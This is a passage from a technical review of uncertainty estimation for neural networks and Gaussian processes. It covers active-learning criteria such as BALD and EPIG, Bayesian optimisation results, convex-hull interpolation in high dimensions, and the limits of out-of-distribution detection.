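"NOMU: Neural Optimization-based Model Uncertainty" compares NOMU with other methods for optimising four standard test functions and a set of random neural networks in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. Each method started with 8 random evaluations and then chose 64 more, one at a time, each at the input with the highest upper bound. The table gives the average final regret, the difference between the true maximum and the best output found, as a share of the true maximum.

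| Method | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMU | 0.029 | 0.084 | 0.112 |
| Gaussian process | 0.050 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Gaussian process, own calibration | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.117 |
| MC dropout | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.139 |
| Deep ensembles | 0.052 | 0.115 | 0.171 |
| Hyper deep ensembles | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.137 |
| Random search | 0.193 | 0.235 | 0.280 |

NOMU had the lowest average regret in 5 and 20 dimensions, though in 20 dimensions its lead over the self-calibrated Gaussian process is within the margin of error. Dropout had the lowest in 10 dimensions, but its 95% interval overlaps with NOMU's, and its result depends heavily on one test function, the G-function, on which it also ranked first in 5 dimensions.

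Dropout probably did well, even though its uncertainty traps the search, because of a safeguard that Heiss and colleagues added. Whenever a method proposed an input too close to one it had already evaluated, they doubled c, up to 15 times, until the proposal moved away. They also tried two starting values of c for each method, which gave the bounds an average width of either 0.05 or 0.5 after the first eight evaluations, and reported the better result. With the narrow bounds, exploration came mainly from the safeguard. Dropout's winning result in 10 dimensions used the narrow bounds (its regret with the wide ones was 0.121), so the win is weak evidence about the quality of its uncertainty.

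The safeguard works only if uncertainty varies across inputs. If σ is the same everywhere, a larger c raises every upper bound equally and the proposed input does not change. For NOMU, Heiss and colleagues also made the training penalty ten times as strong as in their regression experiments, which pushes uncertainty at known inputs closer to zero.

*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) reports a more recent comparison. On four synthetic functions, networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo performed about as well as ensembles. This is only weak evidence that an accurate posterior brings little benefit in optimisation, because the Monte Carlo approximation may not have been very accurate. It used only 50 samples after 50 warm-up steps, far fewer than the 250,000 or more that Foong and colleagues used.

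An optimiser can skip many gaps. If the best output so far is 0.8 and the upper bound in a gap is 0.6, evaluating a point there is unlikely to improve on 0.8, however poor the prediction is. Active learning for prediction can't skip a gap for this reason, because errors matter wherever the model will make predictions.

### When is a gap worth a query?

The Gaussian process in the earlier example has a length scale of 1 and noiseless data at −1 and 1. Suppose the next query can be anywhere from −2 to 2. The variance is 0.35 at 0 and 0.63 at both ends, so the largest-variance rule places the query at an end, such as 2.

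How much would that query reveal about the gap? Cohn (1993), in *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, uses a formula for the effect of one query on the variance elsewhere. For a query at q with noise variance σ², the variance at x falls by

cov(x, q)² / (var(q) + σ²),

where the covariance and the variance are those that remain after the existing data. In the example, the covariance between the values at 0 and 2 is −0.195. It is negative because the function's value at 1 is fixed, so a function that rises steeply through that point tends to be high at 2 and low at 0. Without noise, a query at 2 lowers the variance at 0 by 0.195²/0.627 = 0.06, from 0.35 to 0.29. A query at 0 removes the variance there completely, and it also lowers the variance at both ends from 0.63 to 0.52.

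The largest-variance rule goes back to MacKay's *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992). Cohn's rule instead picks the query that leaves the lowest average variance over the inputs of interest. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026) still lists both as standard methods for placing sensors one at a time. The two rules pick different queries in this example, and the average in Cohn's rule also depends on where the model will be used.

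| Where the model will be used | Average variance now | After a query at 0 | After a query at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.213 | 0.094 | 0.137 |
| −1 to 1 (the gap) | 0.177 | 0.009 | 0.143 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.249 | 0.178 | 0.015 |

If the target distribution is uniform from −2 to 2, the middle of the gap is the best single query, even though the prediction there is more certain than at the ends. A measurement in the middle reduces uncertainty about inputs on both sides, while half the inputs around an end lie outside the target range. If the model will only be used to the right of 1, querying at 2 is much better.

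The largest-variance rule eventually queries the gap. After queries at 2 and −2, the largest remaining variance is 0.24, at 0. The order matters when the budget may run out before the rule reaches the gap.

Both rules depend on the model's uncertainty estimates being correct. MacKay warns that information-based criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, and that this may be their main weakness. In the earlier example, the model is a straight line but the true function is x². If queries and predictions are restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, both rules place queries at the ends, because measurements there determine the slope best. More queries at the ends reduce the model's estimated uncertainty at 0, where its prediction is wrong. A few queries placed at random or in the widest gaps can check for this kind of error with little extra effort.

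### Information about the model or about its predictions

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, choose the query whose label should reveal the most about the model. Their criterion, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), is

BALD(x) = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

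Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. For two labels, it reaches its maximum of one bit when both are equally likely. The individual predictions come from different parameter settings that are plausible given the data, so BALD is high where each setting gives a confident prediction but the settings disagree.

This lets BALD distinguish the two kinds of gap in classification. Between clusters of different classes, the two models gave probabilities of 12% and 88%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of one bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.53 bits, so BALD is 0.47 bits. Between clusters of the same class, where the models gave 98.2% and 99.97%, BALD is only 0.008 bits. If both models give 50% because the label really is random, BALD is zero, but a rule based only on total uncertainty would keep querying that input.

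In regression with constant noise, the second entropy is the same everywhere, so BALD selects the input with the largest variance. In the example, it therefore selects the edge over the gap, and without a limit on the domain it would select inputs even further out.

In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) consider a Gaussian process that will only make predictions at inputs between 0 and 1, and place M queries at M, 2M and so on up to M². They prove that as M grows, the information gained about the function tends to infinity, but the information gained about its value at any input between 0 and 1 tends to zero. This happens because each query provides information about the function near that query and almost none about the distant region where predictions are needed.

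They propose measuring the expected predictive information gain (EPIG) instead, which is how much information a candidate's label is expected to give about the label of a random input from the target distribution. To compare the two criteria in the running example, we assume new outputs have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the target distribution is uniform from −2 to 2. The values are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

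| Candidate | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (gap) | 1.79 | about 0.5 |
| 2 (edge) | 2.08 | about 0.3 |
| 20 (far input) | 2.31 | 0 |

BALD ranks the far input first and the gap last, and EPIG reverses the order. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on EPIG, traces the criterion to MacKay, who proposed measuring the average information about predictions at a fixed set of inputs.

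In their first experiment, Bickford Smith and colleagues classified two-dimensional inputs with a Gaussian process. The input distribution had long tails, so a larger pool contained more extreme inputs. BALD tended to choose these, and the classifier's accuracy fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 candidates and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did far worse than random selection, while EPIG still performed well. The pool and the test inputs came from the same distribution, so a shift between them can't explain BALD's failure.

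On three UCI classification datasets, with random forests and dropout networks, EPIG matched BALD in some cases and clearly beat it in others. EPIG also beat BALD on three versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The first had balanced classes, the second had a pool in which some digits were ten times as common as others, and the third required the model only to tell 1s from 7s while the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG's advantage was largest in the third version. It kept most of its advantage even when it used the pool to approximate an unknown target distribution.

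These experiments show the downside of selecting irrelevant inputs, but they don't test gaps directly. EPIG also can't correct a model's overconfidence in a gap. If all the plausible parameter settings give the same prediction at a candidate input, its label carries no information about which setting is right, so BALD and EPIG are both zero there.

### Coverage first, uncertainty later

*Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts EPIG to estimating how a treatment's effect differs between people. *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) adapts it to TabPFN and a similar prior-fitted network, TabICL. Because these networks need no retraining, Frey can add a candidate with each of its possible labels and see how the predictions at the target inputs change.

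Frey compared ten selection rules on 20 classification datasets, mostly with a budget of 100 labels. The score is Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect predictions. These are the final averages for TabICL:

| Rule | What it labels | Final κ |
|---|---|---|
| Core-set | The candidate farthest from all labelled inputs | 0.520 |
| Random | Any candidate | 0.536 |
| Hybrid | Uncertain candidates, spread over the input space | 0.549 |
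| Target coverage | The candidates nearest to the targets that are farthest from labelled inputs | 0.564 |
| Nearest neighbour | The candidates nearest to the most uncertain targets | 0.570 |
| Frey's version of EPIG | The candidates most informative about the targets | 0.578 |

Core-set and target coverage both fill empty regions without using the model's uncertainty. Core-set did worse than random selection, probably because the candidate farthest from the labelled data is often an outlier. Target coverage did better than random, because it fills only the empty regions where the model has to make predictions. These results suggest that a gap's distance from the labelled data is a reasonable reason to query it only if the model has to make predictions there.

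The best rule also changed as labels accumulated. The hybrid rule led for the first 40 labels. The nearest-neighbour rule overtook it at about 50, and Frey's version of EPIG did so at about 60. Frey argues that a model's uncertainty is unreliable when it has very few labels, so spreading the labels out works better at first. The nearest-neighbour rule was statistically indistinguishable from the EPIG version and about eight times faster.

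Both rules need the target inputs, or a representative sample of them, before labelling starts. Frey tested only classification and didn't try a rule that switches from one criterion to another, though the results suggest it could help.

### Pools and designed inputs

In the Naval study, the algorithm chose from a pool of existing inputs. The central clusters contained no labelled examples but many candidates, so these gaps were sampling gaps, and a better estimate of uncertainty was enough to fill them. If a gap is instead a hole in the support, a pool drawn from the training distribution contains no candidates from it. The model's uncertainty in the hole then has no effect on a rule that picks the candidate with the largest variance.

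Measuring inputs from a pool can still reduce the uncertainty in a hole if the function is smooth. For the instrument with two operating modes, the hole lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Adding noiseless measurements at these edges to those at −1 and 1 reduces the variance at 0 from 0.35 to 0.02 under the Gaussian process with l = 1, because each pair of nearby measurements shows the slope at that edge. Under the Wiener process, whose paths have no slope, the variance falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. Noise also removes much of the benefit, since it obscures the slope. If every measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance under the Gaussian process falls from 0.36 to 0.19.

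EPIG can find such queries because the candidates and the target inputs can come from different places. Bickford Smith and colleagues discuss targets that nobody can label, for example because of privacy rules, and suggest choosing the candidates that are most informative about them. Targets in a hole can be treated the same way.

In other applications, such as the optimisation experiments in *NOMU* and the auctions for bundles of items, the algorithm can propose any input in a region. It can therefore sample inside a gap in the existing data, where one measurement may be more useful than thousands outside it.

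But a proposed input may be impossible to produce, like a measurement at 0 with the two-mode instrument. On Naval, where most of the variation lies along one direction, a point chosen freely from the 14-dimensional box would usually combine readings in a way unlike anything in the dataset. If uncertainty is high in such regions, active learning proposes points there and wastes the experimenter's time. Limiting the search to inputs the experimenter can produce avoids this, but requires knowing where those inputs lie.

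A gap that can't be measured matters only if the model will later receive inputs from it, for example from a newer instrument without the two modes. In that case, the best queries are at the edges of the gap, and predictions must include any remaining uncertainty until someone can measure inside it.

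## Does the distinction hold in high dimensions?

With one input variable, a new input either has training inputs on both sides or it doesn't. Real problems often have dozens of variables, and an image has thousands. With that many, almost every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data, even if it comes from the same distribution. If being within the data range means being inside the hull, hardly any new input lies in a gap between training inputs.

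### How much data would fill the hull?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as predicting at an input inside the training data's convex hull, and extrapolation as predicting at one outside it. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, interpolation almost never happens. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already argued that a model has to extrapolate even to new inputs from its own training distribution, because the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary.

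Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem about N training inputs drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new input falls inside the hull tends to zero if N is below

2^(d/2)/d.

For d = 100, this is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion inputs. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about a million training images.

In their version, the theorem also states that the probability tends to 1 when N is above the threshold. That part is wrong, and the true requirement is far larger. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, half of all inputs lie more than 0.9931 from the centre. A flat plane through a new input at that distance, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts a small slice off the ball. If the slice contains no training inputs, the new input is outside the hull. The slice fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − 0.9931²), or 0.117, which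 has about 10⁻⁹³ of the volume of the full ball. So it would take something like 10⁹³ training inputs before most new ones could fall inside the hull. With around 2⁵⁰ training inputs, a few are only beginning to fall inside the hull of the others.

*Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) confirms that the number of inputs needed to fill a ball grows faster than exponentially with dimension, while the number needed to fill a cube grows exponentially. For the cube, the number rises by a factor of about 2.14 per dimension, to roughly 4 million inputs in 20 dimensions and 10³³ in 100. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) proves that at least exponentially many inputs are necessary for a broad class of distributions on convex shapes.

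Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues cut patches of increasing size from the centres of images and checked how many test patches lay in the hull of the training patches. The share fell roughly exponentially with the number of pixel values, and was negligible well before the patches reached the size of the full image. They then repeated the check on random selections from the 512 features that a trained network computes from the images.

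| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify such images well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of whether a model will generalise.

Using a box as the data range gives nearly the opposite answer. With n training inputs, a new value of one variable falls between the smallest and largest training values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With 1,000 training inputs and 100 independent variables, a new input is within range on every variable, and so inside the box, with probability 82%. The hull would contain practically none of these inputs. With many variables, whether a typical new input lies in a gap or outside the data range depends mostly on how the range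 is defined.

The difference between a sampling gap and a hole in the support doesn't depend on either shape. A new input from the training distribution is in the support whether or not the hull contains it, and more data will eventually fall near it, though the amount needed may be very large. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest training input takes about 2^d times as much data, which is a factor of 32 in five dimensions and about a million in 20.

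### Data that vary in few directions

Many datasets have fewer effective dimensions than variables. The Naval dataset that Foong and colleagues used for active learning is one example.

Balestriero and colleagues agree that this helps if the data lie in a flat subspace. In their simulation, inputs from a four-dimensional flat subspace needed no more data to fill the hull when they embedded the subspace in a space with more dimensions. But when the inputs followed a bent one-dimensional path through d dimensions, the required amount of data grew exponentially with d. The amount required depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data.

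When data lie on a curve, whether a prediction counts as interpolation can depend on which coordinates we use. Suppose a machine's only setting is an angle, which the dataset records as horizontal and vertical coordinates on a quarter circle. If the training angles are 0° and 90°, the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An angle of 45° is halfway between the training angles, but its coordinates, (0.71, 0.71), are outside the line segment that forms the hull of the training inputs.

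*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) uses this point to reply to Balestriero and colleagues. Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compressed the 128 values in the last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Between four and eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

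This shows that interpolation can happen in a suitable set of coordinates, but the autoencoder produced those coordinates. Balestriero and colleagues warn that compression can create the appearance of interpolation. They took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and drew them in two dimensions with eight popular methods. In the drawings, many corners appeared to lie among others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check makes his coordinates more credible than a drawing, but it tests only whether they keep the information needed for classification. Compression can still remove differences that don't affect the label.

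Heiss and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the number of variables from the number of directions in which the data vary. They extended their test on random functions to 10 and 20 variables, with 80 and 160 training inputs. The inputs were either uniform over the cube or drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 0.15 in five directions and 0.001 in the rest. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

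| Method | Uniform, 10 variables | Uniform, 20 | Near five dimensions, 10 variables | Near five dimensions, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMU | −0.09 | 0.15 | −1.36 | −1.70 |
| Gaussian process | −0.11 | 0.06 | −1.31 | −1.72 |
| NOMU's predictions, constant uncertainty | −0.12 | 0.07 | −1.25 | −1.68 |

With uniform inputs, varying the uncertainty across inputs gave no benefit over a constant. Heiss and colleagues explain that almost every test input was far from all the training inputs, so a constant was about right. When the inputs lay near a five-dimensional subspace, NOMU beat the constant by 0.11 with 10 variables, but only by 0.02 with 20. These scores are averages over test inputs from the training distribution. An optimiser with constant uncertainty could still get stuck in any number of dimensions.

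Lying outside the hull may also do less harm than the word "extrapolation" suggests. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images lie outside the hull of the training images, both in pixel space and in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the penalty can be mild for certain smooth functions that depend more on some variables than on others. In one dimension, the error within the training distribution falls exponentially as the approximation gets more terms, while the error of stable extrapolation falls only as a power law. With infinitely many variables, both errors fall as a power law, though the extrapolation error possibly falls more slowly.

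### Density of nearby data

If the hull is uninformative, the amount of training data near an input may be a better guide. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) tests both measures on models that predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. Chemists had commonly assumed that these models are accurate because they interpolate.

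Their data covered water and ice, six chemical elements, and a cluster of 13 gold atoms at five temperatures. They counted a test input as inside the hull if it was a weighted average of training inputs, with no negative weights. Every test input was inside the hull when they described each atom's surroundings with two numbers, but almost none were when they used 10 to 20, even for the gold cluster, whose atoms vibrated without changing their arrangement. Among the six elements, the inputs that remained inside the hull were mostly exact copies of training inputs. The models needed the extra dimensions to reach their best accuracy, so they weren't interpolating in just a few dimensions.

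Zeni and colleagues then estimated the density of training inputs around each test input as

(k − 1)/(M · V),

where M is the number of training inputs and V is the volume of the ball that reaches the k-th nearest one. They calculated V using the estimated number of dimensions in which the data really vary, and adjusted k for each test input. Average force errors rose as this density fell, in all the datasets. The exact relationship depended on the model and on how they described the atoms. Bonnasse-Gahot likewise found that closeness to the training data was more strongly related to accuracy than hull membership was.

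Density doesn't distinguish a gap in the data from a region outside it if both are equally sparse. In one dimension this loses useful information, since having data on both sides of a gap can reduce the variance by half or more. In d dimensions, it takes at least d + 1 training inputs to surround a point, so a typical new input gets little of this benefit, and ignoring it loses little. But density also can't distinguish a sparse part of the support from a hole in it.

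### Distance in learned features

Distance and density both depend on how we measure distance between inputs. Heiss and colleagues' fourth desideratum is that the measure should emphasise features that predict the output. A convenient choice is the distance between two inputs' features in the last hidden layer of a trained network.

The cost is that the network can erase a gap. Suppose the true function has two input variables:

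y = x₁ + 3 · (1 − x₂²).

In every training example, x₂ is either −1 or 1, so the last term is zero and y equals x₁. A network can fit the data perfectly with x₁ as its only feature. For a new input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, it predicts 0.5, but the true output is 3.5. A training input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 has the same feature value, so an uncertainty estimate that uses only this feature cannot distinguish the two inputs. Researchers call this feature collapse. NOMU's uncertainty network is less susceptible to it because it receives the original input as well as the prediction network's features, though the training data still provide little signal that x₂ matters.

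Three methods from 2020 and 2021 try to prevent collapse in image classifiers by making the network preserve distances to some extent:

- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) penalises the network if its output reacts too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. Its uncertainty is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre.
- SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) limits how strongly each layer can stretch differences, and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.
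- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) limits the layers in a similar way, then fits a normal distribution to each class's features after training. Low density means high uncertainty.

SNGP and DDU rely on residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g changes by at most c times the change in x, and c is below 1, the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, so two different inputs can never become identical. These bounds loosen with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers could shrink one distance to a thousandth of its size and stretch another by a factor of 58.

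DUQ and DDU can also be overconfident in gaps. Suppose one class consists of two clusters whose features are near −1 and 1. The class centre is then 0, in the middle of the gap, and a normal distribution fitted to both clusters has its highest density there, about 1.6 times its density at the clusters. Both methods would be more confident in the gap than at the data, unless the network moved the two clusters together. SNGP avoids this because the variance of its Gaussian process depends on where the individual training features lie.

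Postels and colleagues compared several of these methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). The methods were good at detecting foreign images but poorly calibrated when the inputs shifted gradually away from the training data.

Preserving distances also has an inherent drawback, because the network keeps irrelevant differences between inputs along with useful ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how much irrelevant differences matter in ordinary image classifiers, using a detector that, much like DDU, fits normal distributions to the classes' features. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated familiar from foreign images improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others,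 so a developer can't choose them without knowing which foreign inputs to expect.

### Auxiliary inputs in 20 dimensions

The same growth in volume affects losses that sample auxiliary inputs. For Bayesian optimisation with 20 variables, Heiss and colleagues used 500 auxiliary inputs, drawn uniformly from a cube in which each variable runs from −1 to 1. Dividing the cube by whether each variable is positive or negative gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 regions, so 500 inputs fall in at most 0.05% of them. If 500 new inputs were drawn at each of 1,024 training steps, about 39% of the regions would contain at least one. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ regions, and almost all of them would stay empty even with redrawing.

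A smooth network doesn't need an auxiliary input in every region, because raising the uncertainty in one place also raises it nearby. The bigger difficulty is that uniform inputs almost never fall close to the data. In the 20-variable test where the data lie close to five dimensions, their standard deviation in the other 15 directions is only 0.03. If those directions line up with the cube's axes, the probability that a uniform auxiliary input falls within two standard deviations of the mean in all 15 is about 10⁻¹⁸. The out-of-sample term then acts almost entirely on inputs unlike any real one, much as an out-of-distribution term does. Its effect in the gaps between training inputs depends on how the network generalises.

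Heiss and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating the auxiliary inputs near the lower-dimensional region where meaningful inputs lie, by drawing them from a large unlabelled dataset or training a generative model to produce them. They think this would probably have improved NOMU's results near five dimensions.

This method reaches sampling gaps that uniform sampling would miss, but an unlabelled dataset from the two-mode instrument would still leave the hole between the modes empty. A generative model may place some inputs there by accident. If it uses a continuous function to turn random noise without gaps into inputs, its outputs can't jump from one mode to the other, so a few must land in between. Their number depends on how sharply the model switches between modes, which is unrelated to how uncertain predictions in the hole should be.

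Developers could instead take random weighted averages of pairs of training inputs. For the two-mode instrument, about 45% of these would fall in the hole. On curved data, the averages fall outside the region of meaningful inputs, just as the straight line between 0° and 90° leaves the circle. Developers would then have to average in coordinates that follow the curve. Without such coordinates, someone has to decide which holes matter and supply inputs for them.

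### New combinations of familiar features

Many holes in high dimensions are combinations of values that never occur together. Suppose a factory runs its machines either hot and slow or cold and fast. A hot, fast machine has a familiar temperature and speed, so it lies inside the box around the data, but the combination is new. With 20 settings that each have two values, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and 1,000 examples cover less than 0.1% of them.

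Whether a model should be uncertain about a new combination depends, again, on the functions it allows. If the effects of the 20 settings add up, 21 numbers determine the output for every combination, and 1,000 varied examples are plenty to estimate them. If the settings interact, the output for an untried combination may be impossible to predict from those examples. In the factory, temperature and speed always change together, so even an additive model can't separate their effects.

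Li and colleagues argue that methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs measure the wrong thing. Methods based on features measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and methods based on the output measure whether the model is uncertain which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. Training a classifier to distinguish cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck if some of the dog's features match a truck's.

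In one experiment, a network was trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector based on feature distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. To find the limit for any detector that uses a network's features, a linear classifier was also trained directly on the features of both familiar and foreign images. Even with this access to foreign images, and with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error stayed above 5% on the hardest comparison.

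They extend the criticism to model uncertainty, arguing that it vanishes with enough training data even though foreign inputs still exist. They support this with a Bayesian output layer on fixed features, which became worse at detecting foreign images as the training set grew. This is expected with fixed features, because enough data determine all the weights and leave no uncertainty anywhere, as with the straight line. The argument doesn't hold for every model, since a Wiener process stays uncertain in the two-mode instrument's hole no matter how much data accumulates on either side. The criticism is strongest where a network's features don't distinguish a new combination from a familiar one, because no distribution over the output weights can recover the difference.

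Adding examples of unfamiliar inputs during training helps only if they resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model will meet. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third class for "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training another classifier to be unsure about a broad set of outliers lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which should have kept the same label. In the factory, adding examples with hot, fast settings could make the model more uncertain about that combination, but examples from an unrelated process might not, and could make it needlessly unsure about ordinary variations.
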